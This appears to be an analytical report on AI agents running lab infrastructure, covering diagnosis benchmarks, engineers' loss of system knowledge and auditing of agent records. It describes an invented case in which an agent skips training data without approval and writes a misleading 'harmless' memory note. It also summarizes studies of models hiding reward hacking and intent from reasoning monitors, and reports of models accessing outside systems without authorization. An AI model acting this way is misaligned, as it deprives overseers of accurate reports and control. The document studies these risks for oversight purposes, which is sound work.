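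An AI agent may name the right cause of a failure without collecting the evidence to confirm it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) gave 11 models simulated failures in two cloud applications and checked which evidence they collected. GPT-5, now an older model, named the right cause without the confirming evidence in 33% of cases on one application and 29% on the other. A post-mortem based on such an investigation would be accurate but give later readers little reason to believe it.

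### What agents can recover

Agents can also find out things that no engineer on the team knew. On New Year's Eve 2025, Palcuie noticed that server errors from Claude Opus 4.5 were rising and asked Claude to look into them. Within seconds, Claude traced them to the image-processing code. That code had been live for weeks without causing this error, so Claude opened some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images.

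Claude then searched for who was sending them. About 200 accounts had started sending 22 images at roughly the same time that night. They belonged to a group of about 4,000 accounts created in the same period with the same pattern of email address. The other 3,800 had been dormant since 28 December. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors, because this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have passed the errors to another team as an ordinary bug and would never have alerted the people who deal with account abuse.

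Nobody knew that the number of images mattered, so it wasn't documented. The servers had kept the requests, and Claude was willing to run query after query to follow a hunch, where a person on a holiday shift would probably have dropped it. Claude also had written help from a skill Palcuie had made, which explains how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and from a company-wide file on which data tables to use.

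In another incident, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training pointed Claude Code at the logs. Claude Code found the line of code that was crashing before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. OpenAI's data agent reads the code that fills a table to learn what the table leaves out. An agent that can search everything can still find a lot of knowledge that nobody wrote down for a reader.

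The philosophical argument is also weaker than it was. Collins gave speaking one's native language in acceptable phrases as an example of an ability that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to write acceptable phrases from text, without anyone stating the rules. Naur used the example of faces, and ordinary phones now recognize their owners' faces. His argument may show that a list of rules can't contain a programmer's theory, but it doesn't show that only people can have one. By Ryle's standard, an agent that could explain a program, justify its parts and extend it sensibly would have a theory of it.

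Such a theory would be less durable than group A's, because the agent mostly has to form it again in each session from the code, logs and notes it can find. If none of these includes the reason for the missing database test, the agent can only guess at what an engineer who was in the meeting could explain.

However, the engineer may have forgotten, or may misremember. In Collins's account, the Russian physicist left a piece of sapphire in Glasgow and said it had a high Q. The Glasgow group tried for three weeks to measure a high Q and failed. When they wrote to him, he checked his Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. People who understand a system also leave, or move to work that interests them more. Xerox's technicians knew a lot that the manuals lacked, but before Eureka most of it never got beyond the local team. An agent's files should be compared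 with a real team, whose members forget things and leave.

### Newer tests of finding causes

Palcuie's experience dates from early 2026, and he expected the models to improve. One measure of their progress is Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), which tests models on 59 failures in systems that run on Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing software across many machines. For each failure, the model gets a snapshot of the alerts, logs and measurements and has to name the components that caused it. It scores zero if it misses one, and loses points for each wrong component it adds. When the test came out in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. In the later ranking on the test's web page, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%.

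Investigating for longer didn't make the models more accurate. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored 30%. Models that investigated too much tended to report symptoms that merely coincided with the failure, which is close to the mistake Palcuie kept correcting. The test gives no direct evidence about knowledge of a system's past, because its snapshots include no history.

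Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested whether knowledge from past failures helps GPT-5.2 diagnose a failure. They gave the model the unusual measurements from a half-hour period containing a failure and asked for some or all of three facts: the component responsible, the type of fault and the time it began. They kept the measurements the same and varied the accompanying rules for telling faults apart.

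An agent wrote the most successful rules. It was given the correct causes of past failures in one deployment of the system, traced how the evidence led to each cause, and drew general rules from this. Every rule had to cite a specific measurement or log entry. The researchers then tried the rules on a second deployment, which had the same layout but its own components.

| Rules given to the model | Failures diagnosed in full |
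| --- | --- |
| None | 14.1% |
| Written by a model that knew only the types of fault and the names of the measurements | 19.2% |
| Written by the researchers with Claude Code, after inspecting past failures | 24.4% |
| Mined by an agent from past failures | 35.9% |

The agent's rules described patterns that the researchers' own rules apparently missed. The difference between the two sets was nine failures out of 78, so some of it may be luck, and the best result still left almost two thirds of the failures without a full diagnosis. But the gain over having no rules was statistically significant. General advice on how to investigate had no measurable effect. The model did somewhat better when the researchers removed a five-step procedure from the prompt, though that difference could be chance. This suggests that a broad instruction about correlation and causation might not have helped Palcuie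 much, and that his team would get more from a growing collection of specific cases.

The method requires somebody to already know what caused each past failure. The benchmark's makers supplied the causes. A company would have to take them from its post-mortems. If Claude had drafted those post-mortems and nobody had checked them, the agent could turn six or seven misdiagnoses of a lost cache into a rule about adding servers.

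## What engineers stop learning when agents do the work

Anyone who checks an agent's post-mortem needs to know the system already. Engineers have mostly learned their systems by repairing things themselves and by asking and answering questions. At AI labs, agents now do a growing share of the repairs and answer many of the questions.

### Where the questions go

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) charts a decline in new posts per day in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams also held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to spend the time on other improvements to its systems.

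The researchers have probably been taking their questions to agents. Over the same months they used agents much more for technical help, and OpenAI says colleagues find agents excellent at troubleshooting the research infrastructure. The researchers are unlikely to have had fewer problems, because they were contributing code faster and each running more experiments, which would normally lead to more questions.

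*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) described a similar change a year earlier, based on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. People now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee sent Claude 80% to 90% of their questions, although they also asked far more questions than before. Another depended on their team 80% less but called the remaining 20% crucial. About half reported no change in how their team worked together.

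The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part. Models then were much weaker than today's, so the share of questions that go to colleagues has probably fallen further.

Neither company tested what its staff knew. A researcher who asks an agent why a job failed may learn at least as much as she would from a colleague. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but thought they now got better answers and learned faster. Researchers would also stop posting in the help channel if they had learned the infrastructure well enough not to need help.

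The labs' figures do show that agents still need people who know the work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes a second OpenAI report from November, agents' success without human help rose as follows:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

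Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Even in October, agents failed at more than half of the tasks in both groups unless someone stepped in. In September, OpenAI had reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. A researcher has to recognize that the agent is on the wrong track to intervene usefully, and she may have learned to recognize this by doing such tasks herself.

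Engineers are likely to lose practice fastest at the tasks agents do best. Figures reported by Udinmwen suggest that at OpenAI this task is checking training runs. Engineers there still have plenty of reason to work on inference code, but much less to watch a training run themselves.

### What people learn from a repair

An engineer Anthropic interviewed said that when you debug a hard problem yourself, you read documents and code that turn out to be irrelevant, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works." Claude goes straight to the problem, so engineers learn less along the way. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could later recall the details in conversation, but now has to ask an AI.

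Palcuie learned Anthropic's serving system by being on call for it during his first three months. He called this a fast and very effective but stressful way to learn, and he later trained the rest of the team. His experience with outages also let him reject Claude's diagnosis of the lost cache. An engineer who joins today may read Claude's diagnoses before forming her own, and it could take her much longer to learn when to doubt them.

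Even so, Palcuie would like agents to take over the routine part of the job. Engineers lose sleep when they are on call, and he thinks they do more good by redesigning a system so that a whole class of incidents can't happen. They would learn a lot from that work too. But to redesign a system, they need to know how it fails, and he learned that on call.

Repairs and questions also teach people who weren't looking for an answer. Suppose a researcher's job keeps stopping after six hours, and she posts the error in the help channel. Ben, who looks after storage, asks which pool she is using. Dia adds that her jobs have done the same since the upgrade in March. The researcher gets her fix and learns to ask Ben about storage. Ben learns that the upgrade is still causing trouble, and a few colleagues who read the exchange pick up some of this.

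If an agent fixes the job in four minutes, the researcher may get a good explanation, but Ben hears nothing. LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026) describes the same effect between junior and senior engineers. The junior gets a faster and more patient answer from an AI, but the senior no longer finds out what the junior was struggling with, and both learn less about who knows what. A team could reduce the loss by having the agent post its findings where Ben would see them, as Anthropic's on-call agent does in Slack, though the researcher still wouldn't have learned to ask Ben.

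As agents improve, an engineer's part in a repair can shrink to approving it. The Rundown AI cites an Anthropic example in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic estimates, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision.

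InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports a discussion between people from Uptime Labs, Chime and Rootly. They argued that once AI handles the routine failures, people will be left with the unusual and ambiguous ones. Engineers would have less practice when they faced these, and would know less about what had already happened because they would join after the AI had done much of the investigation. Uptime Labs sells incident training and Rootly sells incident software, so both benefit if companies worry about this. The argument is still plausible, and it matches what Anthropic's engineers say about debugging.

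More software changes could produce more incidents without giving engineers more practice. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week and 2% of them cause an incident, so its engineers handle two incidents a week. With agents, the team makes 1,000 changes a week and 1% of them cause an incident, so there are ten incidents. If agents resolve nine of them, the engineers handle one, half as many as before, even though incidents are five times as frequent.

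The case that reaches the engineers is also likely to be hard. An employee told Anthropic that Claude could let them skip learning a task on an easy case before struggling with a more complicated one. A new engineer on this team would have few easy cases to learn on.

### Five engineers and ten subsystems

The bus factor illustrates how this could affect a whole team. Suppose five engineers maintain a cluster with ten subsystems, and a different pair of them understands each one. Five people form exactly ten pairs, so each engineer knows four subsystems.

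A subsystem is left without an expert only if both of its experts leave. If *k* engineers leave, this happens to *k*(*k* − 1)/2 subsystems, the number of pairs among them. Losing two engineers leaves one subsystem without an expert, losing three leaves three, and losing four leaves six. Six is more than half of the ten subsystems, so the bus factor is 4, which few real teams reach.

Now agents take over the repairs. Nobody resigns, but the agents keep changing the subsystems and the engineers stop keeping up. The team's knowledge might decline like this:

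| Who can explain the subsystems unaided | Bus factor |
| --- | --- |
| Two people for each of the ten | 4 |
| One person for each of the ten, with each engineer knowing two | 3 |
| One person for each of five, with each engineer knowing one, and nobody for the other five | 1 |
| Nobody for six of the ten | 0 |

In the second row the team has lost half of its knowledge, but the bus factor has fallen by only one. After that it drops quickly. In the third row, any single resignation would leave six subsystems that nobody on the team can explain. In the last row, nobody can explain six subsystems even though all five engineers are still on the team.

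The team would have trouble noticing which row applied to it. The agents keep fixing things, so nobody has to explain a subsystem, and colleagues may assume that Ben still knows the storage subsystem because he did a year ago. If the team estimated its bus factor from memory, the estimate could therefore be too high.

Departures would speed up the decline. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of the headcount, according to The Rundown AI. The question was about how much people value the agents, not about staffing plans. But if 40% of this team, or two engineers, left while the rest still knew their subsystems, nobody would know one subsystem and only one person would know each of six others.

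### Students, interns and a trial

Storey's student team, which could no longer make simple changes to its own product, may be a real example of this. With her encouragement, the students had used AI to move faster. She told LeadDev that this worked well at first, since they got products to users and got feedback. They ran into trouble when they tried to act on the feedback. They had lost track of which features they were building and why, and didn't really know who on the team knew what.

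On one team, one student supervised the AI and seemed to be the only person who knew the code. When someone requested a change, the student admitted that every attempt broke something else. Nobody understood the code well enough to change it safely, so the team's bus factor was 0, not the 1 it might have assumed.

This is one teacher's observation, and there was no similar class without AI for comparison. Students in a hurry have always produced software they couldn't maintain. Messy code may also have contributed, although Storey thinks the loss of understanding mattered more. She lists how to measure cognitive debt among the questions researchers still have to answer.

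For now, Storey suggests looking for warning signs. Team members may hesitate to make changes for fear of side effects, rely more on one or two colleagues, or feel that the system is becoming a black box. After her first article, developers told her they had gotten lost in their own projects and found it harder to add features with confidence. A team with good agents might not show any hesitation, though, because an engineer who no longer dares to make a change can ask an agent to make it.

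In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomized trial with 52 junior developers. Those who used an AI assistant scored 17% lower on tests of code comprehension, a difference of nearly two letter grades, LeadDev reports. Among the AI users, those who asked follow-up questions or requested explanations along with the code did well, while those who had the AI write or debug code without trying to understand the result did badly. The developers presumably chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked questions might have learned more anyway.

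Infobip, a software company, then surveyed 96 of its former interns about how much their skills had grown. The company compared people who had interned up to summer 2023 with those who started in winter 2024 or later, when AI assistants were in use:

| Skill | Earlier interns | Later interns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical skills | +2.50 | +1.56 |
| Teamwork | +2.51 | +1.69 |
| Problem-solving | +2.21 | +1.52 |

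The interns' satisfaction with the program rose over the same period, so the company's usual measures did not reveal a problem. But the interns were rating their own current skills. The earlier interns may have credited the internship with what they learned in several years of work afterward, which could explain much of the difference.

Tereza Jurić, who helps run the program, also described two interns who used AI every day and turned to it first when they got stuck. One could explain everything the AI had written and reported the largest growth in a group of ten, while the other accepted the output with little review and reported no growth. Like the trial, this suggests that people can learn while using AI if they try to understand what it produces.

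The trial and the survey both concern beginners. An experienced engineer already understands the system and can follow an agent's explanation of a change, but her knowledge becomes outdated as the system changes, and she may not notice which parts no longer apply. To find out, the team would have to ask her about its own cluster and compare her answers with how the cluster works today, because a coding test wouldn't reveal what is outdated.

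### Forgetting as leverage

Some engineers think the worry about cognitive debt is one-sided. Vivek Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, points out that people often take on debt deliberately. A family with a mortgage gets its house decades earlier than it would by saving, and businesses borrow to grow. People in finance call this leverage because it can multiply both gains and losses. A startup still looking for customers may be wise to write imperfect code quickly, and a team may likewise be wise to let agents build things it doesn't fully understand.

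Haldar also argues that programmers have always made progress by forgetting. An abstraction hides the details of a lower layer so that people can think about a higher one. Someone who writes a phone app doesn't keep the compiler, the operating system and the physics of the processor in mind, and couldn't reason about the app if she did. Even Naur's theory of a program has to leave out most of the machinery to fit in a human head. Haldar thinks the sensible aim is to understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision at hand.

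Some of Anthropic's staff take a similar view. One was glad to have learned to build basic data structures by hand but would rather think about what the code makes possible. Another admitted to losing engineering skills but said those skills could come back if ever needed. A third thought the earlier abstractions had a drawback, because most engineers lost a deep understanding of how programs use memory when they moved to higher-level languages.

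Haldar is right that nobody ever understood everything. In the ten-subsystem example, each engineer knew only four subsystems even at the start, and the team did very well. The comparison with earlier abstractions is weaker, at least for agents that run infrastructure.

Compiler developers work from the programming language's definition, which specifies what each program should do. A user who gets the wrong result can use the definition to show that the compiler is at fault. An engineer can safely forget how a compiler works because its behavior stays within that definition. An agent's notes have no such standard. They grow after each incident, and a line in them can become false without anyone editing it, as the note about the archived checkpoints did. If an engineer forgets how the cluster works, she has to rely on notes that may describe it as it was in March.

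Programmers can also discard a compiler's output and produce it again from the source code. Haldar concedes that this isn't yet true of most code written by agents, although he thinks that for some kinds of app, the description is already what matters and an agent can regenerate the code. A running cluster is harder to regenerate because its behavior depends on settings and stored data as well as code, and much of this comes from past repairs that no description mentions.

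A more serious difference is that no one outside the company understands a lab's private cluster. Few programmers could explain their compiler, but its developers can, and thousands of other users would notice a serious fault. Haldar's other examples also have experts behind them. Drivers, for instance, can ignore the engine because mechanics understand it. If a lab's engineers forget how a subsystem of the cluster works, there may be no one else who knows.

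Borrowing also works best when the borrower knows how much she owes, and a team gets no notice that it has reached the third row of the table. Haldar himself asks whether teams understand the risk they are taking on. His argument is strongest for software that a team could do without, such as a dashboard for a single experiment, and much weaker for the storage that holds every checkpoint. Engineers at Anthropic were already making this distinction in 2025, when one of them gave Claude throwaway research code and kept conceptually difficult problems and design work.

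Haldar worries more about the present halfway stage than about forgetting. Agents are now good enough that engineers don't follow everything they do, but not so good that engineers can stop checking. He cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation in industrial plants left people with the rare, difficult parts of the job and took away the routine work that kept them in practice. If agents became as dependable as compilers, a team could reasonably forget much more. Agents' 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks is far from that, but it had nearly tripled in seven months.

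### Asking an agent to explain the system

An engineer who doesn't know a subsystem could ask an agent to explain it when she needs to. Staff at Anthropic already do something like this. In the 2025 survey, 42% of respondents used Claude daily to understand existing code, and 55% used it daily to fix errors. Claude can read far more of the code than a busy colleague could, and people don't feel bad about taking up its time. Storey counts AI agents among the places where a team's understanding of its system is now spread, along with people, documents and tests. She thinks agents might help teams keep track of dependencies and explain them.

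People can easily confuse getting a problem solved with learning about it. An employee told Anthropic that they didn't know Linux or the version-control program Git very well, and that Claude covered for this well. Most of the infrastructure problems they ran into weren't difficult. Relying on Claude evidently worked, but it gave the employee little reason to learn either program.

Explanations can also be wrong, and a newcomer will have trouble noticing. InfoQ mentions research, discussed by the incident specialist J. Paul Reed, in which people who received AI diagnoses did substantially better than people without AI when the diagnosis was correct, and significantly worse when it was misleading. An engineer who has learned everything she knows about a subsystem from an agent has no independent knowledge for checking the next explanation. She can ask for the evidence, but she still has to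 judge whether it supports the diagnosis, which was the difficulty with the lost cache.

An engineer also has to know there is something to ask. The engineer who changed the archive in June would have thought to ask about notes on checkpoints only if she already had some idea of how the on-call agent dealt with full disks. LeadDev quotes Storey on a developer who was sometimes scared because his system was running and he had forgotten what he was trying to create. Storey described this as losing track of which questions to ask.

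Teaching on demand would probably work better if engineers had to think before they got the answer. Infobip now tells its interns to try a problem before checking with AI, and occasionally tests whether they can solve one without it. An infrastructure team could do something similar with its run logs. An agent would show an engineer the alarms and graphs from an old incident as they looked at the time. She would say what she thought was broken and what she would check next before the agent revealed what happened. Someone who had handled the incident should review the exercise first, because if the agent had the cause wrong, the exercise would teach everyone the mistake.

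InfoQ recommends regular drills and simulations for the same reason, but gives no evidence on how often a team would need them. Drills could never be as varied as real incidents, and those based on old logs prepare people only for failures that have already happened.

Storey proposes a stricter rule, that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. The volume of work makes this hard. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. A researcher who spent one hour studying each eight hours of agent work would need nearly six hours a day, though not all of that work produces changes.

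A team that can't study everything could decide which subsystems its people must be able to explain. Storey suggested to LeadDev that teams put up an architecture diagram and ask who can explain each component. For the ten subsystems, this would take an afternoon and show which ones nobody could explain. It would work best if the engineers explained aloud with the agents switched off, since colleagues could then notice gaps in their knowledge and relearn whom to ask.

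Some engineers at Anthropic deliberately stay in practice. One told Anthropic that they occasionally solve a problem by hand even when they know Claude could do it. This keeps them sharp on the problems they choose, which may not include a subsystem that nobody else can explain.

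## Whether anyone can audit the system from these records

An auditor depends on the records the company has kept. For any change, she needs to find out what the system now does differently, who or what changed it, why, and who approved it.

### A repair at two in the morning

An invented example shows which record answers which question. At 02:10 on 11 February, a training job stops because the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model, can't open a file. The on-call agent changes the loader so that it skips any file it can't open. A second agent approves the change and the job restarts. In May, researchers notice that the finished model is oddly weak in chemistry, and an auditor from another team looks up the change in the version history:

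```
11 Feb 02:31   author: oncall-agent   approved: review-agent
Data loader: skip unreadable files instead of stopping
```

She can see from this and the code what changed and when, but not how many files the loader skipped, because that depended on the data. Luckily, someone had programmed the loader to count them, and the job's output shows that it skipped 6% of the training data, including most of the chemistry papers.

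Next she needs the instruction file as it stood in February, which may differ from the current one:

```
Restart stopped training jobs within 30 minutes.
Changes to training data need approval from the data team.
```

The first line explains the hurry. Whether the second applied is debatable. The agent edited only code and left every data file as it was, yet it changed what the model learned from. The agents' memory has a short entry:

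```
11 Feb: training job stopped on corrupt files. Loader now skips them.
Harmless, only a few files affected.
```

The run log contradicts it:

```
02:14:32  output: cannot open chem/0412: permission denied
02:19:05  reasoning: probably a few corrupt files, safe to skip
02:22:51  edited: loader.py
02:30:48  review-agent: approved, all tests pass
```

The training job didn't have permission to open the files because the data team had moved them to a restricted folder the day before. The files weren't corrupt. The log also shows that the agent never counted the affected files. If the lab's tools had deleted the log after 30 days, the auditor would have had only the memory entry and might have blamed a faulty disk.

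| Question | Version history | Instruction file | Agent memory | Run log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the system do? | The exact code | What the team wanted | The agent's description | Effects the agent checked |
| Who changed it? | An account name | No answer | Sometimes | The session that made the change |
| Why? | A one-line summary | Rules in force at the time | The agent's conclusion | The evidence it had and the reasoning it wrote |
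| Who approved it? | An account name | Who should have | Rarely | The reviewer's reply |

Account names can mislead, because coding agents sign their work in different places. On 20 October 2025, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for the email address that Claude Code adds to its commits and found about 2.7 million matches. They found only 305 for Codex's address, although about 2.1 million branches (separate lines of work on the code) had names beginning with `codex/`. Someone who looked only at commit authors would conclude that Codex had done almost nothing. Some agents also have settings for how they sign commits. If an agent works through an engineer's login, only the engineer's name may appear in the history.

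### Why auditing could get easier

An engineer woken at 02:10 might have made the same mistake and left far less evidence. Her commit message might have read "fix loader". By May she could have forgotten the error message or left the company. The agent's log would still contain the error message and the time of every command.

Written rules are also useful evidence. The version history can prove that the line about training data was in force in February, whereas colleagues might disagree about whether an unwritten custom ever existed. Robbes and colleagues point out that an agent's configuration file can also record which actions the agent may take alone, which need a developer's approval, and which the team forbids. Most teams have probably never written down so precisely what an engineer may do on her own judgment.

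Logs are also easy to search. To check whether agents have mistaken a permission problem for damage on other occasions, the auditor can search all the stored sessions for "permission denied" in an afternoon. Asking engineers would take longer and depend on their memories.

The auditor can test an explanation of an agent's decision in a way she couldn't with a person. She gives the same model the same text up to 02:19, but without the rule about restarting within 30 minutes. Jarmak includes this technique, replaying a run from a changed step, in a handbook on reliable agents. A model's replies vary, so she has to repeat both versions. If the agent skips the files in 18 of 20 replays with the rule and in 5 of 20 without it, the rule probably influenced the decision, even though the agent's reasoning didn't mention it. This test requires the lab to have kept the old model, the harness and the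 complete text of the session.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Without a replay, the auditor has only the reason the agent wrote down. Many models now reason in text before they answer or act, and that text can leave out what influenced them.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a full account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so an auditor shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign of honesty.

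In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a scoring flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time. In five of the six kinds of task, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These models are old, and a model can follow a simple hint with little reasoning. An agent diagnosing a complicated failure probably does more of the necessary work in its written reasoning, so an incident log may be more informative than these figures suggest. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) supports this. A model monitoring an agent for cheating on coding tasks did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions. But after heavy training to avoid the reasoning that the monitor flagged, the agent kept cheating and hid its intention.

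An admission in a model's reasoning is therefore good evidence, but the absence of one proves little. The most reliable line in the February log is the error message, because it came from the storage system and not from a model.

### More sessions than anyone can read

Suppose agents work on the training pipeline in 40 sessions a day, or 14,600 a year. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take almost 4,900 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time.

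The auditor could read a random sample of 300 sessions instead. If 1% of all sessions include an unapproved change, the chance that her sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If there was only one such session all year, the chance is 300 in 14,600, or about 2%. A random sample is therefore useful for detecting a recurring problem but will probably miss an isolated one. She would do better to start with the sessions that matter most, such as those that changed which data the model trained on, but she needs a record that identifies them.

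If the lab keeps logs for only 30 days, an auditor who arrives in May can't sample February at all.

### When agents approve each other's work

The February change was approved without any person taking part. That doesn't necessarily break a rule. On Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, for example, people may review pull requests but don't have to.

A second agent's approval can be weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewer may run on the same model as the author and read the same instruction file and notes. If both tend to assume that an unreadable file is damaged, they will agree for the same bad reason. The tests didn't help either, because they only checked that the loader could skip a file.

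The auditor then has to find out who allowed agents to approve changes to the loader. If the head of infrastructure signed a policy, that person is accountable for it. But during a busy week, someone may have turned on automatic approval for a different kind of change without thinking about training data.

She also has to know whether a rejection would have stopped anything. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, in which a change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, in which a rejection blocks the change. An approval can look the same in the history either way. One way to tell is to find a change that the reviewer rejected and check whether it ever ran.

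Human approvals deserve the same scrutiny. Jarmak describes a reviewer who has a short list of changes and tests that have passed. The record may show that she approved the work but not whether she saw the riskiest decisions.

### Who wrote an entry, and whether anyone altered it

Like the note about archived checkpoints, the February memory entry could mislead every later agent that reads it. A false entry can come from a mistake, a careless edit or sabotage, and the auditor can't tell which from the wording alone. She needs to know who or what wrote the entry, in which session, who reviewed it, and what has changed since.

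Anthropic's on-call agent saves its lessons before anyone reviews them. Nobody has taken responsibility for an unreviewed entry, though it may be correct. A team that can't review everything could at least review the entries that permit actions such as deleting or skipping files.

Files stored with the code have good protection against secret changes. Git computes each commit's identifier from the commit's contents and the previous commit's identifier. If someone later altered the February commit, its identifier and those of all the commits after it would change. An auditor who had a copy of a later identifier from a trustworthy source would notice. A run log in an ordinary text file has no such protection, so as the agent works, the lab should copy each line to storage that neither the agents nor the engineers under audit can edit.

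Jarmak recommends a similar separation for agent memory. One program adds events to a record that nobody can change, and another derives the notes from it, marking each note with the version of the program that produced it. If the notes are poor, the team can derive them again.

These precautions can show that an entry is authentic, but not that it is true. The line about corrupt files, for example, would pass them all.

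### What the law requires companies to keep

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Their provisions on safety plans, incident reports and audits don't mention run logs, instruction files or agent memories. The White House has also obtained voluntary commitments from six companies.

| Rule | Independent audit | What the company must keep |
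| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Not required | Text it redacts from published documents, for five years |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not required | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | The same, plus the full audit report for as long as it offers a model and five years more |
| White House accord | An outside auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | No requirement reported |

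The main duties in the state laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. A faulty repair that leaves a model weak in chemistry is far below that threshold.

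Even so, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the frameworks to cover the risks of a company's internal use of its models, including a model getting around oversight. The company must also send the state summaries of any assessments of these risks, normally every three months. A case where an agent approved changes that only people were allowed to approve might belong in such an assessment. The company would need evidence to write it, but the Act doesn't specify what evidence to keep.

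The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version included outside audits, but lawmakers dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator has broad authority to make rules under the Act. The regulator might be able to use that authority to require better records.

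New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. Suppose a lab had promised in its framework that a person would approve every change to a training pipeline. The February repair would break that promise, and the lab would want records of all its other approvals. Unfortunately, the fines also give companies a reason to promise less.

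The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly audit of whether a company complies with the rules on frameworks. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit.

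An auditor could reasonably argue that the right to see materials includes run logs, since it is hard to judge controls on agents without seeing what some agents did. But that right is of little use if the logs no longer exist. A lab that deleted its logs after 30 days wouldn't obviously have violated the audit provisions, because they require it to keep only the audit report.

The company may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets, but they would make it much slower to trace one change through four kinds of record. The company publishes a redacted version of the report, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois state body has an explicit right to the full version.

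*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that signatories of the White House accord agreed that companies should have controls to prevent their models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, and that an outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether those controls work. Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. To judge whether a control would prevent a fifth case, an auditor would need a record of what the models did.

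*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Those standards would be a natural place to specify how long a lab keeps its agents' logs and who may edit them.

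### When an agent summarizes the evidence

Faced with 14,600 sessions, an auditor will probably have an agent read them. If she has to work on the lab's premises, it may have to be the lab's own agent. Its summary of the February incident might read:

```
11 Feb: a storage fault corrupted a few files. The on-call agent
changed the loader to skip them. Review approved the change.
```

This summary accurately reflects the memory entry and the agent's reasoning, but it is wrong about the cause and the number of files. From the summary alone, the auditor can conclude only that a person or an agent wrote these things down. To establish the cause, she needs evidence that the agents under audit didn't write, such as the storage system's error message or its record of who changed the permissions. Jarmak applies the same principle to finished work, where an agent's report can at most mark a task as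 ready for checking, and marking it complete requires independent evidence.

An auditor can check an agent's summary more easily if she requires the agent to cite a log line for every statement and then checks the important ones herself. A summary that reports no unapproved changes is harder to check, because there is no line to look up. Her trust in it should depend on how often the agent would have noticed such a change.

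She can measure that by testing the agent on sessions whose problems she already knows. A random set of sessions would make a poor test because it would contain too few problems. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items have a defect, so a representative set of 100 items contains only two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The auditor could instead collect 40 sessions with known unapproved changes. If the agent finds 36, it misses about one in ten changes of that kind, and perhaps more of the kinds she didn't think to include.

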